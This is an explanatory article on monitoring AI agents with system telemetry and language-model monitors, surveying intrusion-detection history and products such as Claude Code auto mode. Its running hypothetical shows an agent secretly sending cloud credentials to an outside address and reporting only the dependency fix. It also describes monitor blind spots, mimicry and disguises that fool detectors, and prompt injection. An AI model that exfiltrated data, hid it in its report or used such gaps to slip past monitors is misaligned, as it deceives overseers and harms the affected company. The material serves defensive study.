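# Behavioral telemetry and semantic monitoring for detecting misaligned AI agent actions

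## What an agent's action looks like to each kind of monitor

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so the text it produces causes actions on real systems. Companies use agents to write and test software, operate web browsers and maintain servers. Agents with this much access can do damage, some of it through misaligned actions. A misaligned action is one the agent takes on its own that its developer or user did not authorize and would object to.

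An agent's actions leave evidence in behavioral telemetry and in the text that passes through the agent. Behavioral telemetry is the machine-level record of programs starting, files opening, network connections, logins, and processor and memory use. Security teams already collect it for other purposes, and research on detectors that use it goes back to the 1980s. A semantic monitor, which can be a person or a second language model, reads the agent's reasoning, tool requests or answers and judges what they mean.

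### How an agent turns text into actions

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a program that connects the two, often called the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how these parts interact in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, open a page or use another program. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final answer.

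In Codex, a tool call is a few lines of structured text containing the name of the tool (such as `shell`), the command and the folder to run it in. The model often writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before a call. The transcript consists of the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer.

The copy of the transcript on the user's machine may be incomplete. In Bolin's example, the reasoning arrives as a short summary next to an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted. A company that monitors its own Codex agents therefore reads summaries of the reasoning.

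### One action in seven records

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to repair a failing build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program. The build fails because the project depends on a library version that no longer exists. The agent corrects the version number and the build passes. While doing this, it also writes and runs a small script that reads a file of cloud credentials and sends the contents to an outside address. The agent's closing message mentions only the dependency fix.

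| Layer | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "The package registry may need a login. I will look for a stored key and test it." |
| Tool call | `shell`, command `python3 check_registry.py`, 1.4 seconds, no error |
| Process tree | agent → bash → python3 |
| System calls | open `/home/dev/.cloud/credentials`; read 412 bytes; connect to 203.0.113.7, port 443; write encrypted bytes |
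| Network flow | build machine to 203.0.113.7, port 443, 2 kilobytes out, 5 kilobytes in |
| Resource counters | one processor core busy for about a second, then several minutes of heavy compiling |
| Final message | "I fixed an outdated dependency and the build now passes." |

Someone reading the chain of thought would at least want to know which key and which registry. But a model doesn't have to write down its reasons, and a written plan doesn't prove that the model acted on it. The final message is even weaker evidence because it is true, so someone who compares it with the developer's request will find nothing wrong.

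The tool call gives the exact command, but here the command is only the name of a script. The script's contents appear in the earlier call that created the file, so a monitor that judges each call by itself will miss what the script does. If the script had come with the project, the transcript might never contain its text. More generally, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that application logs cover only the events that participating software reports, and that scripts, native programs and child processes can all do things those logs don't record.

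The process tree shows which program started which. It links `python3` to the agent but doesn't record what `python3` then did. Counting the processes doesn't help much either, because an unusual number may mean only that somebody switched agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents). In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten frameworks on the same eleven coding tasks, and MetaGPT launched 117 programs per tool call while CAMEL launched 3.

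A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or a network connection. These calls give a monitor the most incriminating detail, because their arguments include the path of the credentials file and the outside address. On Linux, monitors often collect system calls with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

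But the reason for the call is missing. Many honest repairs read a credentials file, because private package registries require a login. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about `/etc/crontab`, the file in which Linux schedules recurring jobs. Whether a write to that file is benign or malicious depends on the request behind it. In the paper's comparison, application-level tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse record prompts, responses and the tool calls that the framework declares, but miss what happens outside the framework. System-level tools such as Falco and Tracee capture the activity but lack the conversation that would explain it.

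System-call telemetry also produces a great deal of data. Taylor, Araujo and Shu (2021), in *Towards an Open Format for Scalable System Telemetry*, found that Linux Audit, for years the standard collector, lost events under load and produced too much output for use at cloud scale. Their format merges related calls into summaries, so a thousand reads of one file become a single entry with a counter.

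Network records have long been compressed in a similar way. NetFlow, the most popular format, reduces a session to the two addresses, the two ports, the protocol and the volume of traffic. In the failing build example, the record shows a couple of kilobytes sent to an unfamiliar address on the port that most encrypted web traffic uses, but not the content or the program that sent it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that network telemetry gives only partial visibility and needs to be combined with data from the host.

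Resource counters are nearly useless in this case. Reading and sending 412 bytes uses too little to notice next to the compiling, and coding agents' resource use already fluctuates widely. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured peak memory at 15.4 times the average. Hong found that the choice of framework accounts for 53% of the variation in peak memory and the task for only 4%. A counter that can hardly distinguish one task from another will not distinguish an honest repair from one that includes a small theft. Periodic samples can also miss a process that starts and ends between two readings.

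Tool-call logs can be used for either behavioral telemetry or semantic monitoring. The 2026 performance study *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* uses them as telemetry, recording each operation's type, start and end times, input and output sizes, and cost. In those fields, the script looks like any other short command that ended without an error. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a semantic monitor for agents that operate a computer through its screen. DeAction gives a language model the proposed action, the user's request, a summary of earlier steps and the current screen. It needs no access to the chain of thought. A monitor of this kind would have a good chance of detecting the credentials if it were given the script's text.

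### Older answers from intrusion detection

Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* hypothesized that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally. If so, a program could find break-ins by comparing the system's audit records with a statistical profile of each user's normal activity, including how often certain events occur, how much time passes between them and how many resources they consume.

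That approach is anomaly detection, which flags behavior that differs from a learned record of normal behavior. It would catch the script if agents on that machine had never contacted 203.0.113.7. It would also raise a false alarm when the company moved to a new package registry.

Signature detection compares events with a list of known bad patterns. It would catch the script only if the address was already on a list of malicious servers. Patterns that are too general can also cause false alarms. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum searched a computer's whole memory for traces of attack tools, and the string "adore", the name of one such tool, caused false alarms.

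Specification-based detection describes what a program may do and flags everything else. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* explains that the approach was developed because detectors of known misuse depend on knowing a program's vulnerabilities in advance, and those are often subtle and hard to find. A specification for the build job might allow it to read the project folder and contact the package registry, and the script would violate it twice. Specifications suit programs with a narrow job, but Bao and colleagues observe that an agent turns the same request into different actions on each run. A specification loose enough to allow every legitimate repair will therefore let some harm through.

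All of these approaches run into what researchers call the semantic gap, the distance between low-level events and what they mean. The term, in this sense, comes from 2001 work on virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. An intruder inside a virtual machine can't easily reach a security program that runs underneath it. But at that level the program handles memory pages and disk blocks, while its author wants to write rules about files, users and programs.

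Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a detector of this kind, Livewire. To check whether an intruder had altered sshd, the program that accepts remote logins, Livewire had to find where sshd's code was in memory and which parts of it were on disk at that moment. It did this through a translation library that relied on detailed knowledge of the operating system's internal structures, and an intruder who changed those structures could mislead the library. Garfinkel and Rosenblum accepted these difficulties because an intruder can disable a detector inside the host, even though it can observe the host in detail, and a detector on the network is hard to attack but can observe little of what happens on the host.

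For agents, the semantic gap involves a different kind of missing information. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the gap between an agent's intent, expressed in ordinary language, and the system calls that follow from it. A library can translate an operating system's structures because they are fixed and documented, but the meaning of "repair the build" depends on what the particular developer would accept.

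### Misaligned, hijacked or mistaken

An alarm does not show why the agent acted. The script in the failing build has at least three possible explanations. The model may have taken the key, without anyone suggesting it, because the key would give it access to more systems, which is misalignment. The library's documentation may have contained planted text telling agents to upload a "diagnostic" file, and the model obeyed. In that case the agent was hijacked through what security researchers call prompt injection. Or the model may have mistaken the outside address for the company's own registry and sent the key as a login, which is an error.

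Harmful actions with different causes can leave identical traces on the machine. The cause lies in what the model read and how it responded, but the harness receives only the resulting command. Cui and colleagues assume that harmful system calls may come from injected instructions, hallucination or unintended behavior of the agent software. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) adds badly configured tasks and over-optimized goals to these causes. Outsiders have even less information. The paper points out that the owner of an affected system may see the loss or some odd requests, but nothing about the agent that made them.

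A full transcript can identify a hijacking, because the planted text appears in it as a tool result before the harmful step. Zheng and colleagues tested a case similar to the failing build, in which a project's README file led an agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's account file to an outside server. Separating misalignment from error is harder because it depends on the model's reasons, and the reasoning in the table above ("look for a stored key and test it") fits both. Other problems can also be mistaken for misalignment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which this happened with poisoned shared memory, meaning corrupted notes that several agents reuse.

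Revoking the key is the right first step in every case, but the remedy after that depends on the cause. Removing the planted text deals with that particular hijacking, and a clearer configuration may prevent the error. A misaligned model, however, could do something similar in a task that has no planted text and no ambiguity.

Published results often don't separate these causes. Ning and colleagues use "misaligned" for any action that does not serve the user's request. Of the 1,000 such actions in their test set, 562 followed malicious instructions, 210 caused harm through the agent's own failings and 228 were irrelevant to the task but harmless. Unprompted misconduct is too rare to collect in quantity, so they produced some of their cases by inserting harmful detours into normal runs. The test set has no category for an agent that pursues its own aim. A monitor's score on this set largely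 measures how well it catches hijacked agents.

### Counting hits and false alarms

The counts for the basic measures come from the same test set, in which human annotators labeled each of the 2,264 actions. The table shows DeAction's results with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judging model. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentages that Ning and colleagues report.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
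|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned actions | 768 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Aligned actions | about 86 | about 1,178 | 1,264 |
| All actions | about 854 | about 1,410 | 2,264 |

The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 768 of 1,000, or 76.8%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 86 of 1,264, or 6.8%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real, here 768 of 854, or 89.9%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad, here 44%.

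The share of bad actions, 44%, is high because the researchers kept only the attack runs that succeeded. A working agent would presumably misbehave less often. Precision depends on the base rate, so the same monitor, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, will have much lower precision where bad actions are rare.

A detector's false alarm rate also depends on which cases reviewers judge harmless. *AgentTracer* (2026) tested a detector of injected instructions on 100 agent runs that contained none. The detector flagged 38 of 394 steps. Reviewers judged that 25 of the 38 did depart from the user's intent and excluded them, which left 13 false alarms among 369 legitimate steps, a rate of 3.5%. If all 38 had counted as false alarms, the rate would have been 9.6%. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per run, because the 13 false alarms could affect as many as 13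 of the 100 runs.

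## How detectors work on system calls, network flows and resource use

A detector needs a reference to compare telemetry with. This is harder to find for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent can write a program and run it a minute later, when there is no record of how that program normally behaves.

### Short sequences of system calls

Early anomaly detectors mostly profiled users. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) instead profiled Unix programs that run with full administrative rights. These programs can do the most damage, and each has a limited range of behavior. A program's complete list of system calls is rarely the same from one run to the next, but its code doesn't change, so the same short sequences of calls keep appearing.

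The detector slides a window along the calls from normal runs and stores every sequence that appears in the window. It then slides the window along a new run and counts the sequences it has not stored.

Suppose the window is three calls long and the normal run consists of open, read, write, close, open, read, close. The store then holds five sequences:

- open, read, write
- read, write, close
- write, close, open
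- close, open, read
- open, read, close

A later run consists of open, read, connect, write, close.

| Window in the new run | In the store? |
|---|---|
| open, read, connect | no |
| read, connect, write | no |
| connect, write, close | no |

All three windows are mismatches, although `connect` is the only new call. One unfamiliar call makes every window that contains it a mismatch, so mismatches tend to come in clusters.

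A harmless run can produce mismatches too. If the program reads two files in turn (open, read, close, open, read, close), the sequence "read, close, open" is new because the normal run ended right after its second file. One of the four windows is then a mismatch. To avoid this, the normal runs must cover nearly everything the program legitimately does.

The 1996 detector stored pairs of calls, whereas this example stores whole windows. For each call, it recorded which calls followed it one place later, two places later and so on. With a window of three, it would make seven comparisons on the new run above, and five of them would fail.

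Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages through it, which varied in length, content, forwarding and other features, and recorded 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, about 1,500 pairs described all of the calls, and few new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

Forrest and colleagues then measured the share of mismatches during attacks. An attack that made sendmail append text to a file of the intruder's choice scored 4.1%. Another, which overwrote part of the running program with the intruder's own code, scored between 1.5% and 4.2%. A third abused an old mail alias to alter files and scored only 0.3%. A misconfiguration that made two accounts forward mail to each other, which was not an attack, scored 1.8%. Any threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would also have flagged this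 forwarding loop. They set no threshold, so the paper has no detection or false-alarm rate.

They expected to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password, because the programs would then behave normally. Later researchers added mimicry attacks, which the method can miss because the attacker keeps to call sequences that look normal. The method also ignores the arguments of each call, such as the file path or network address. In the failing build, the script opens a credentials file, reads it, connects to an outside address and writes to the connection. A harmless script that reads a settings file and contacts the package registry makes the same calls in the same order, so it gets the same score.

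A list of system-call sequences is a crude model of a program, and better statistics might have improved on it. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, 1999) compared four methods on data from eight Unix programs. Much of the data came from real use, including fifteen months of print jobs at the University of New Mexico. Their basic method used whole windows of calls. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, 1998) had done the same after finding that pairs of calls separated normal and abnormal runs less well.

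| Method | What it learns from normal runs | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence list | Which windows occur | 96.9% |
| Sequence list with frequencies | Which windows occur and how often; very rare ones count as mismatches | 96.9% |
| Rule learner (RIPPER) | Rules that predict the last call in a window from the earlier ones | 95.3% |
| Hidden Markov model | Hidden states of the program, with probabilities for the next call and the next state | 96.9% |

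Warrender and colleagues set the thresholds for these detection rates so that each method caught more than 95% of the intrusions. The three methods that use windows raised an alarm when enough of the last 20 windows were mismatches, which takes advantage of the clustering. The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average, but it took about two months to train on the largest data set, while the other methods took a few hours. Treating rare sequences as suspicious made the results worse.

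Results varied more between programs than between methods. False-alarm rates differed by orders of magnitude across programs, and were highest for sendmail and the New Mexico print jobs, even though sendmail had the largest training set. Warrender and colleagues attributed the variation mostly to the complexity of the programs and their environments. They noted that a false-alarm rate of one window in a thousand is too high to be practical. Many runs are about a thousand calls long, so almost every harmless run would trigger an alarm.

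They concluded that the choice of data matters more than the choice of model. If that holds for agents, a more powerful model will not make up for telemetry that leaves out the file name and the address.

### Permitted calls derived from the program itself

Detectors that learn from normal runs of a program raise false alarms when the program does something harmless that was not in the training data. Wagner and Dean (2001), in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis*, avoided this by deriving the permitted system calls from the program's source code instead.

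A simple model lists all the system calls that a program's code contains, and the detector raises an alarm if the program makes any other call. A stricter model also captures the order of the calls by following the possible paths through the code. For example, if the code reads a file and then either writes or closes it, only `write` and `close` may follow that `read`, and a `connect` at that point triggers an alarm.

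When two parts of a program call the same function, the path model still allows the function to return to the wrong part, which the real program never does. Wagner and Dean's strictest model rules this out by tracking which part called the function, but this made their prototype impractically slow on some programs.

The model contains every system call that the source code can produce, so a run that follows the code can't trigger an alarm, provided the analysis covers all the code. The detector catches attacks that make a program do something its code doesn't contain, such as an attack that injects new machine code into a running mail server.

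This is specification-based detection with the specification generated automatically. Ko, Fink and Levitt, whose work Forrest and colleagues discuss, instead wrote specifications by hand in a special language, listing a program's permitted system calls and their arguments. This takes more labor, and the writer may forget to permit a legitimate action, but a handwritten specification can forbid things that the program's code does.

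That advantage is decisive in the failing build. The agent's script contains the instructions to read the credentials and send them away, so a model derived from the script would permit both. A model derived from `python3`, which runs the script, would also permit both, because `python3` can make nearly any system call. A specification for the build job would still work, because its writer bases it on what the job requires and doesn't need to see the script in advance.

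### Port scans as a sequential test

Intruders often look for vulnerable machines by trying to connect to many addresses on a network. They don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail. Older detectors only counted the addresses that a source contacted. Bro, the network monitor at two research laboratories in Berkeley, flagged a source after it contacted 20 addresses. A high limit gives the intruder time to learn about the network, and a low one flags harmless visitors.

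*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) replaced the fixed count with a statistical test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each attempt to reach a new address, the detector updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed successes and failures if the source is a scanner, divided by their probability if the source is harmless.

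Let *p* be the probability that a harmless host's attempt succeeds and *q* the probability that a scanner's attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, then after *s* successes and *f* failures the ratio is

(*q* / *p*)^*s* × ((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))^*f*

Jung and colleagues set *p* to 80% and *q* to 20%. Each failure then multiplies the ratio by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each success multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4.

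The threshold for an alarm is the desired detection rate divided by the acceptable false-alarm rate. For 99% detection and 1% false alarms, that is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.

| Failures in a row | Likelihood ratio | Alarm at 99? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 16 | no |
| 3 | 64 | no |
| 4 | 256 | yes |

Four straight failures are therefore enough. If a scanner happens to find one live machine, it takes five failures, or six attempts in all, to reach the same ratio. The detector classifies the source as harmless when the ratio falls to a lower threshold, (1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.01) = 1/99. Four straight successes bring the ratio to 1/256, which is below that threshold. While the ratio is between the two thresholds, the detector waits for another attempt.

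The threshold limits false alarms because a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a harmless host to produce any series of outcomes that ends in an alarm. Adding up the probabilities of all such series shows that the detection rate must be at least 99 times the false-alarm rate. Since the detection rate can't exceed 100%, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 1/99, or about 1.01%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the ratio eventually crosses one of the thresholds.

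The length of the test depends on the success rates. With the values above, a scanner makes 5.4 attempts on average before the test ends. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time, the average would rise to 11.8, because they would be harder to distinguish from harmless hosts.

In a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test caught all 122 scanners that Bro had flagged, after four attempts on average. It also flagged 33 (1.2%) of the 2,811 hosts that Jung and colleagues considered harmless. Twenty-nine of those 33 were web crawlers and proxies, which can fail to connect often because they follow broken links or pass on requests from infected machines.

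The labels behind these figures are weaker than they look. Jung and colleagues could not independently tell which of the remaining hosts were scanners, so they separated harmless from suspect hosts partly by the share of failed connections, which the test also measures. They acknowledge that the argument is "nearly circular." The 122 scanners are better evidence because Bro identified them by a different rule.

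Unlike the system-call detectors, this test requires no training on the particular program or site, so it works even on a script that an agent wrote a minute ago. An agent that searches an internal network for other machines will often fail to connect, for the same reason that an intruder does. This makes a port sweep, like the one that set off an alert at OpenAI, relatively easy to detect. But an agent that follows old links while researching on the web could resemble a crawler. The test would also find nothing in the failing build, because the script made a single successful connection, which lowers the ratio to 1/4.

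### Hidden model training in GPU readings

Resource counters are much more useful for detecting long, heavy computation than a theft as brief as the one in the failing build. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a detector that determines whether a GPU, the type of chip most AI models run on, is training a model.

They designed it for regulators and cloud companies that want to find developers who conceal training runs, and they didn't test it on agents. But an agent that trained a model without authorization would put the same load on the hardware.

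The detector reads nine counters once per second. They cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the chip. None of them reveals the model or its data. The detector divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates features for each one, such as average power, how much the readings vary, how regularly they repeat, and how closely power and memory use move together. Each of the 400 decision trees in a random forest then classifies the window, and the forest combines their results into a probability that the chip is training a model.

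The method works because training a model takes more computation than using a finished one. Producing an answer takes only a forward pass through the model's network. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each of the model's weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. A developer can spread this energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

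Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-center hardware. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers tried to disguise 421 of them. The non-training runs included answering questions with already trained language models, generating images, running scientific simulations, processing video and mining cryptocurrency.

On runs outside its training data, the detector had an accuracy of 98.2%, a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, 98.15%. The false-alarm rate is still substantial for continuous monitoring. With 120 thirty-second windows in an hour, ordinary work would trigger between three and four false alarms an hour on average. An operator could raise the probability required for an alarm, but the detector would then miss more training.

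Disguised training was harder. In five rounds, the researchers designed new disguises and then retrained the detector on them.

| What the detector faced | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Disguises that were in its training data | 100% |
| New disguises from the first round | 59–100% |
| New disguises for training on several GPUs at once | 99.6–100% |
| New disguises designed with knowledge of the detector's internals | 43–87% |

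The ranges in the table come from tests in which Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises out of the detector's training data. The 43% shows that an evader who has studied the detector can do well, at least on a single chip. Training a large model takes many chips, though, and the traffic between them gives the detector additional signals. The result also depends on accurate counters, and Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents the monitored party from falsifying them. An operator whose agent has full administrative rights over a machine would need a similar guarantee.

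### Sommer and Paxson's argument about anomaly detection

Jung and colleagues modeled both scanners and harmless hosts, and Rahman and Tajdari trained their detector on examples of both training and other work. A strict anomaly detector, by contrast, has only a record of normal behavior. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson considered the consequences of this and asked why hardly anyone used machine-learning anomaly detectors on real networks, even though many papers had reported good results.

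"Outside the Closed World" mainly argues that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate messages, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from legitimate behavior and has to treat everything else as suspect. This is sound only if the examples cover all legitimate behavior, which is the "closed world" assumption the title refers to.

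Sommer and Paxson argue that other features of intrusion detection make this worse. Normal network traffic varies enormously, even within one organization and over short periods. Errors do more harm than they do in book recommendations, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can cause serious damage. Even when a detector correctly reports unusual activity, the analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful under the organization's own rules. Finally, attackers adapt, and researchers have few realistic public data sets on which to test detectors.

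To make anomaly detection work, Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow, well-understood target and being able to explain why the chosen features reveal it. The port-scan test meets both conditions, since someone scanning an unfamiliar network makes many failed connection attempts. GPU monitoring also meets them, since the extra energy use comes from the backward pass. Forrest and colleagues' detector had an easier task than the anomaly detectors Sommer and Paxson had in mind, because sendmail's code was fixed, which kept its normal behavior narrow.

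### When the monitored program is an agent

Some of the software around an agent still behaves predictably. The harness, the compiler and the package manager are ordinary programs with fixed code, so a record of their normal system-call sequences remains valid when an agent starts them. A detector could use that record to spot code injected into the compiler, but it wouldn't catch an agent misusing a program that worked as intended. A standard file-transfer tool makes much the same calls whether it sends a test report or a key.

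The difficulty is greatest with interpreters such as `python3`, which execute whatever the agent has written. If the record of normal behavior comes from a few scripts, the next harmless script is likely to produce unseen sequences, but a record built from thousands of varied scripts will contain so many sequences that a harmful script may produce nothing new.

Warrender and colleagues stopped collecting training data once fewer than one new sequence appeared per ten runs. The same rule could test whether an agent's scripts have a usable baseline. If new sequences never become that rare, every new task will continue to produce false alarms.

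A baseline of tool calls avoids the variety of system calls, but tool names carry little information. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of 665,453 steps by Claude and Codex agents, a few tools account for most calls, and command execution is the most common for both providers. In the failing build example, the theft and the repair both appear as `shell`. The commands themselves are more informative, but they vary almost without limit, and judging them requires some understanding of what they mean.

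A second check can filter out false alarms caused by unfamiliar but harmless work. *CloudShield* (He and Lee, 2021) describes such a check for cloud servers. Its detector uses a model to predict the readings of a processor's built-in performance counters, such as the number of instructions executed, and raises an alarm when the distribution of prediction errors changes. It then pauses the server's main task and compares the remaining activity with known attacks and approved harmless programs. He and Lee report that this removed up to 99.0% of false alarms.

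Approved programs in CloudShield carry certificates that identify their exact code. This suits a server that runs the same backup program every night. A script that an agent has just written has no certificate, and if the agent changed one line of a certified script, the certificate would no longer match.

Monitoring whole runs offers a better chance, because an operator can give an agent the same test task as many times as the operator is willing to pay for and record what it does. A company can't replay a year of internet traffic under controlled conditions, so repeatable agent runs partly address Sommer and Paxson's complaint about data.

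Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, took this approach in 656 runs with Anthropic's Claude models. Its detector compares the number, order and variety of tool calls in each run with a baseline of clean runs, without reading the model's reasoning. The company reports a precision of 100% on well-defined tasks but says the signal is unreliable on vague ones.

The difference between the two kinds of task fits Sommer and Paxson's argument. An honest agent has fewer ways to do a well-defined task, so clean runs resemble each other, but a vague task allows many legitimate approaches, so an unusual run is only weak evidence of misalignment.

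The 100% precision figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because precision measures only how many alarms were correct. A detector that flagged one run out of 656 would reach 100% if that run was bad. Datadog's summary, which describes a conference talk, gives neither the detection rate nor the number of misaligned runs. It does report that a 30% slice of the misaligned runs looked completely normal. If that means 30% of all misaligned runs, the detector caught at most 70%. The experiments also included prompts designed to provoke misconduct, and an agent that misbehaves unprompted may leave a different pattern.

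Datadog found that only comparing the agents' outputs exposed the runs that looked normal. In the failing build, however, comparing the finished code would reveal nothing, because an honest agent would have delivered the same corrected version number. The operator would have to compare everything that left the machine.

*Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Agent Anomaly Detection, which Google made available to selected customers in September 2026. A lightweight statistical pass scans all the logs and flags unusual sessions. A language model then examines those sessions in depth and produces a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. The system looks for misuse of tools and privileges, endless loops, rising resource use, and agents that abandon their assigned role.

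In one example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling its listing tool until it has retrieved the whole catalog. The calls produce no errors and don't explicitly violate policy. The number of calls is unusual, but whether it is a problem depends on what the user wanted and what the company allows. A statistical detector has no access to either. Google's system therefore uses a semantic monitor as its second stage, which can use both kinds of information because the system requires customers to record the agent's prompts and responses.

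This arrangement saves money because the expensive model reads only a small part of the traffic, but it also limits what that model can catch. If Google's statistical pass missed the same kinds of runs as Datadog's detector, the language model would never examine them, however accurate it is. Pogorelec reports no detection or false-alarm rates for either stage, so the size of this loss is unknown.

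Google also plans to let customers define anomalies specific to their business, using plain-language descriptions and fixed rules, and test these definitions on past traffic. For example, a customer could forbid an inventory agent from exporting the whole catalog. This moves the system toward specification-based detection, which suits agents because the limits of an agent's job change much less often than its methods.

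### Provenance graphs and decoys

A provenance graph records how data and control moved through a machine. Its nodes are programs, files and network connections, and its links are events such as reading, writing and starting a program. In the failing build, the important parts of the graph are these:

- agent → wrote → `check_registry.py`
- agent → started → bash → started → `python3`
- `check_registry.py` → supplied code to → `python3`
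- credentials file → supplied data to → `python3` → sent data to → 203.0.113.7

A detector can search the graph for a path from a sensitive file to an address outside the company. The path would exist regardless of the order of the system calls or the script's name, even if the script had saved the key in a temporary file and a second program had sent it an hour later. An analyst can also start from an alarm and follow the links backward to its origin or forward to other files that the program changed.

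The graph uses the arguments that call-sequence detectors discard, so it suits agents better. But a legitimate login to a private package registry creates the same kind of path, so the detector still needs a list of addresses allowed to receive the credentials.

Long-running programs can also add false links to the graph. If a program reads a hundred files and then sends a message, the graph links the message to all hundred, because the system calls don't show which file influenced it. An agent's harness reads many files and web pages and starts many programs in a session, so the graph can quickly link almost everything to everything else.

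Decoys don't depend on a model of normal behavior either. A security team might put a fake cloud key in a file on the build machine and set up an alert for any attempt to log in with it. No legitimate job needs the key, so an attempt to use it is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, even if the agent's program is completely new. (Datadog also calls its detector a tripwire, but that one relies on the baseline of clean runs.)

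An alert on opening the decoy file would produce false alarms that an alert on using the key would avoid, because a coding agent may open the file while searching a whole folder for unrelated text. A decoy also detects only the agents that take it. The script in the failing build read the real credentials file and would not have touched a fake key in the next folder.

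## How monitors read an agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs

Telemetry can show that the script in the failing build read a credentials file and contacted an outside address, but not whether the developer would have approved. A semantic monitor has a better chance of judging this, because it compares what the agent did with what the developer asked for. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so most semantic monitors are language models, and people look only at the cases those models flag.

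### The parts of a semantic monitor

Designing a semantic monitor means choosing its input, instruction, form of verdict and threshold, and who receives its alarms. Two commercial products make these choices differently. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Auto-review in Codex each use a language model to approve or block actions that previously required a click from the user. Those clicks offered less protection than they seemed to, since users accepted 93% of the approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

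Auto mode's monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls because they might contain planted instructions, and the agent's prose because it might lead the monitor to a wrong decision. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer also receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing information, but rarely does.

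Other monitors read only the agent's finished work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model that reviews every code change proposed inside OpenAI. The paper finds that the model works much better with access to the whole project than with the change alone. In the case of the failing build, such a reviewer would miss the theft unless the agent had submitted the script along with the fix.

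The monitor's instruction contains the policy. In auto mode, a fixed part of the instruction requires the monitor to judge a command by its real effect and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. More than twenty rules list what to block, such as sending internal data outside, disabling logs or searching credential stores for usable keys. Exceptions allow standard logins and installing packages that the project already lists. Customers can edit the rules and name the addresses they trust. By default, the monitor trusts only the code repository the agent is working in.

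A monitor's verdict can be a single word, a number or a set of categories. An early version of OpenAI's reviewer, added in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, approved an action only if its risk score was below 80, and refused it if the review itself failed. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a later version returns a risk level from low to critical, an estimate of how clearly the user authorized the action, and a written rationale. Because it estimates risk and authorization separately, the reviewer can approve a dangerous action that the user requested.

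The threshold sets how suspicious an action must look before the monitor blocks it. Auto mode uses two thresholds. In a fast first pass, a model answers yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before deciding.

| | False-alarm rate, 10,000 real tool calls | Detection rate, 52 real unauthorized actions | Detection rate, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
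|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 83% | 94.3% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but also clears some actions that the first pass rightly flagged. The 52 unauthorized actions are the most realistic test because they come from employees' own sessions. With so few actions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%.

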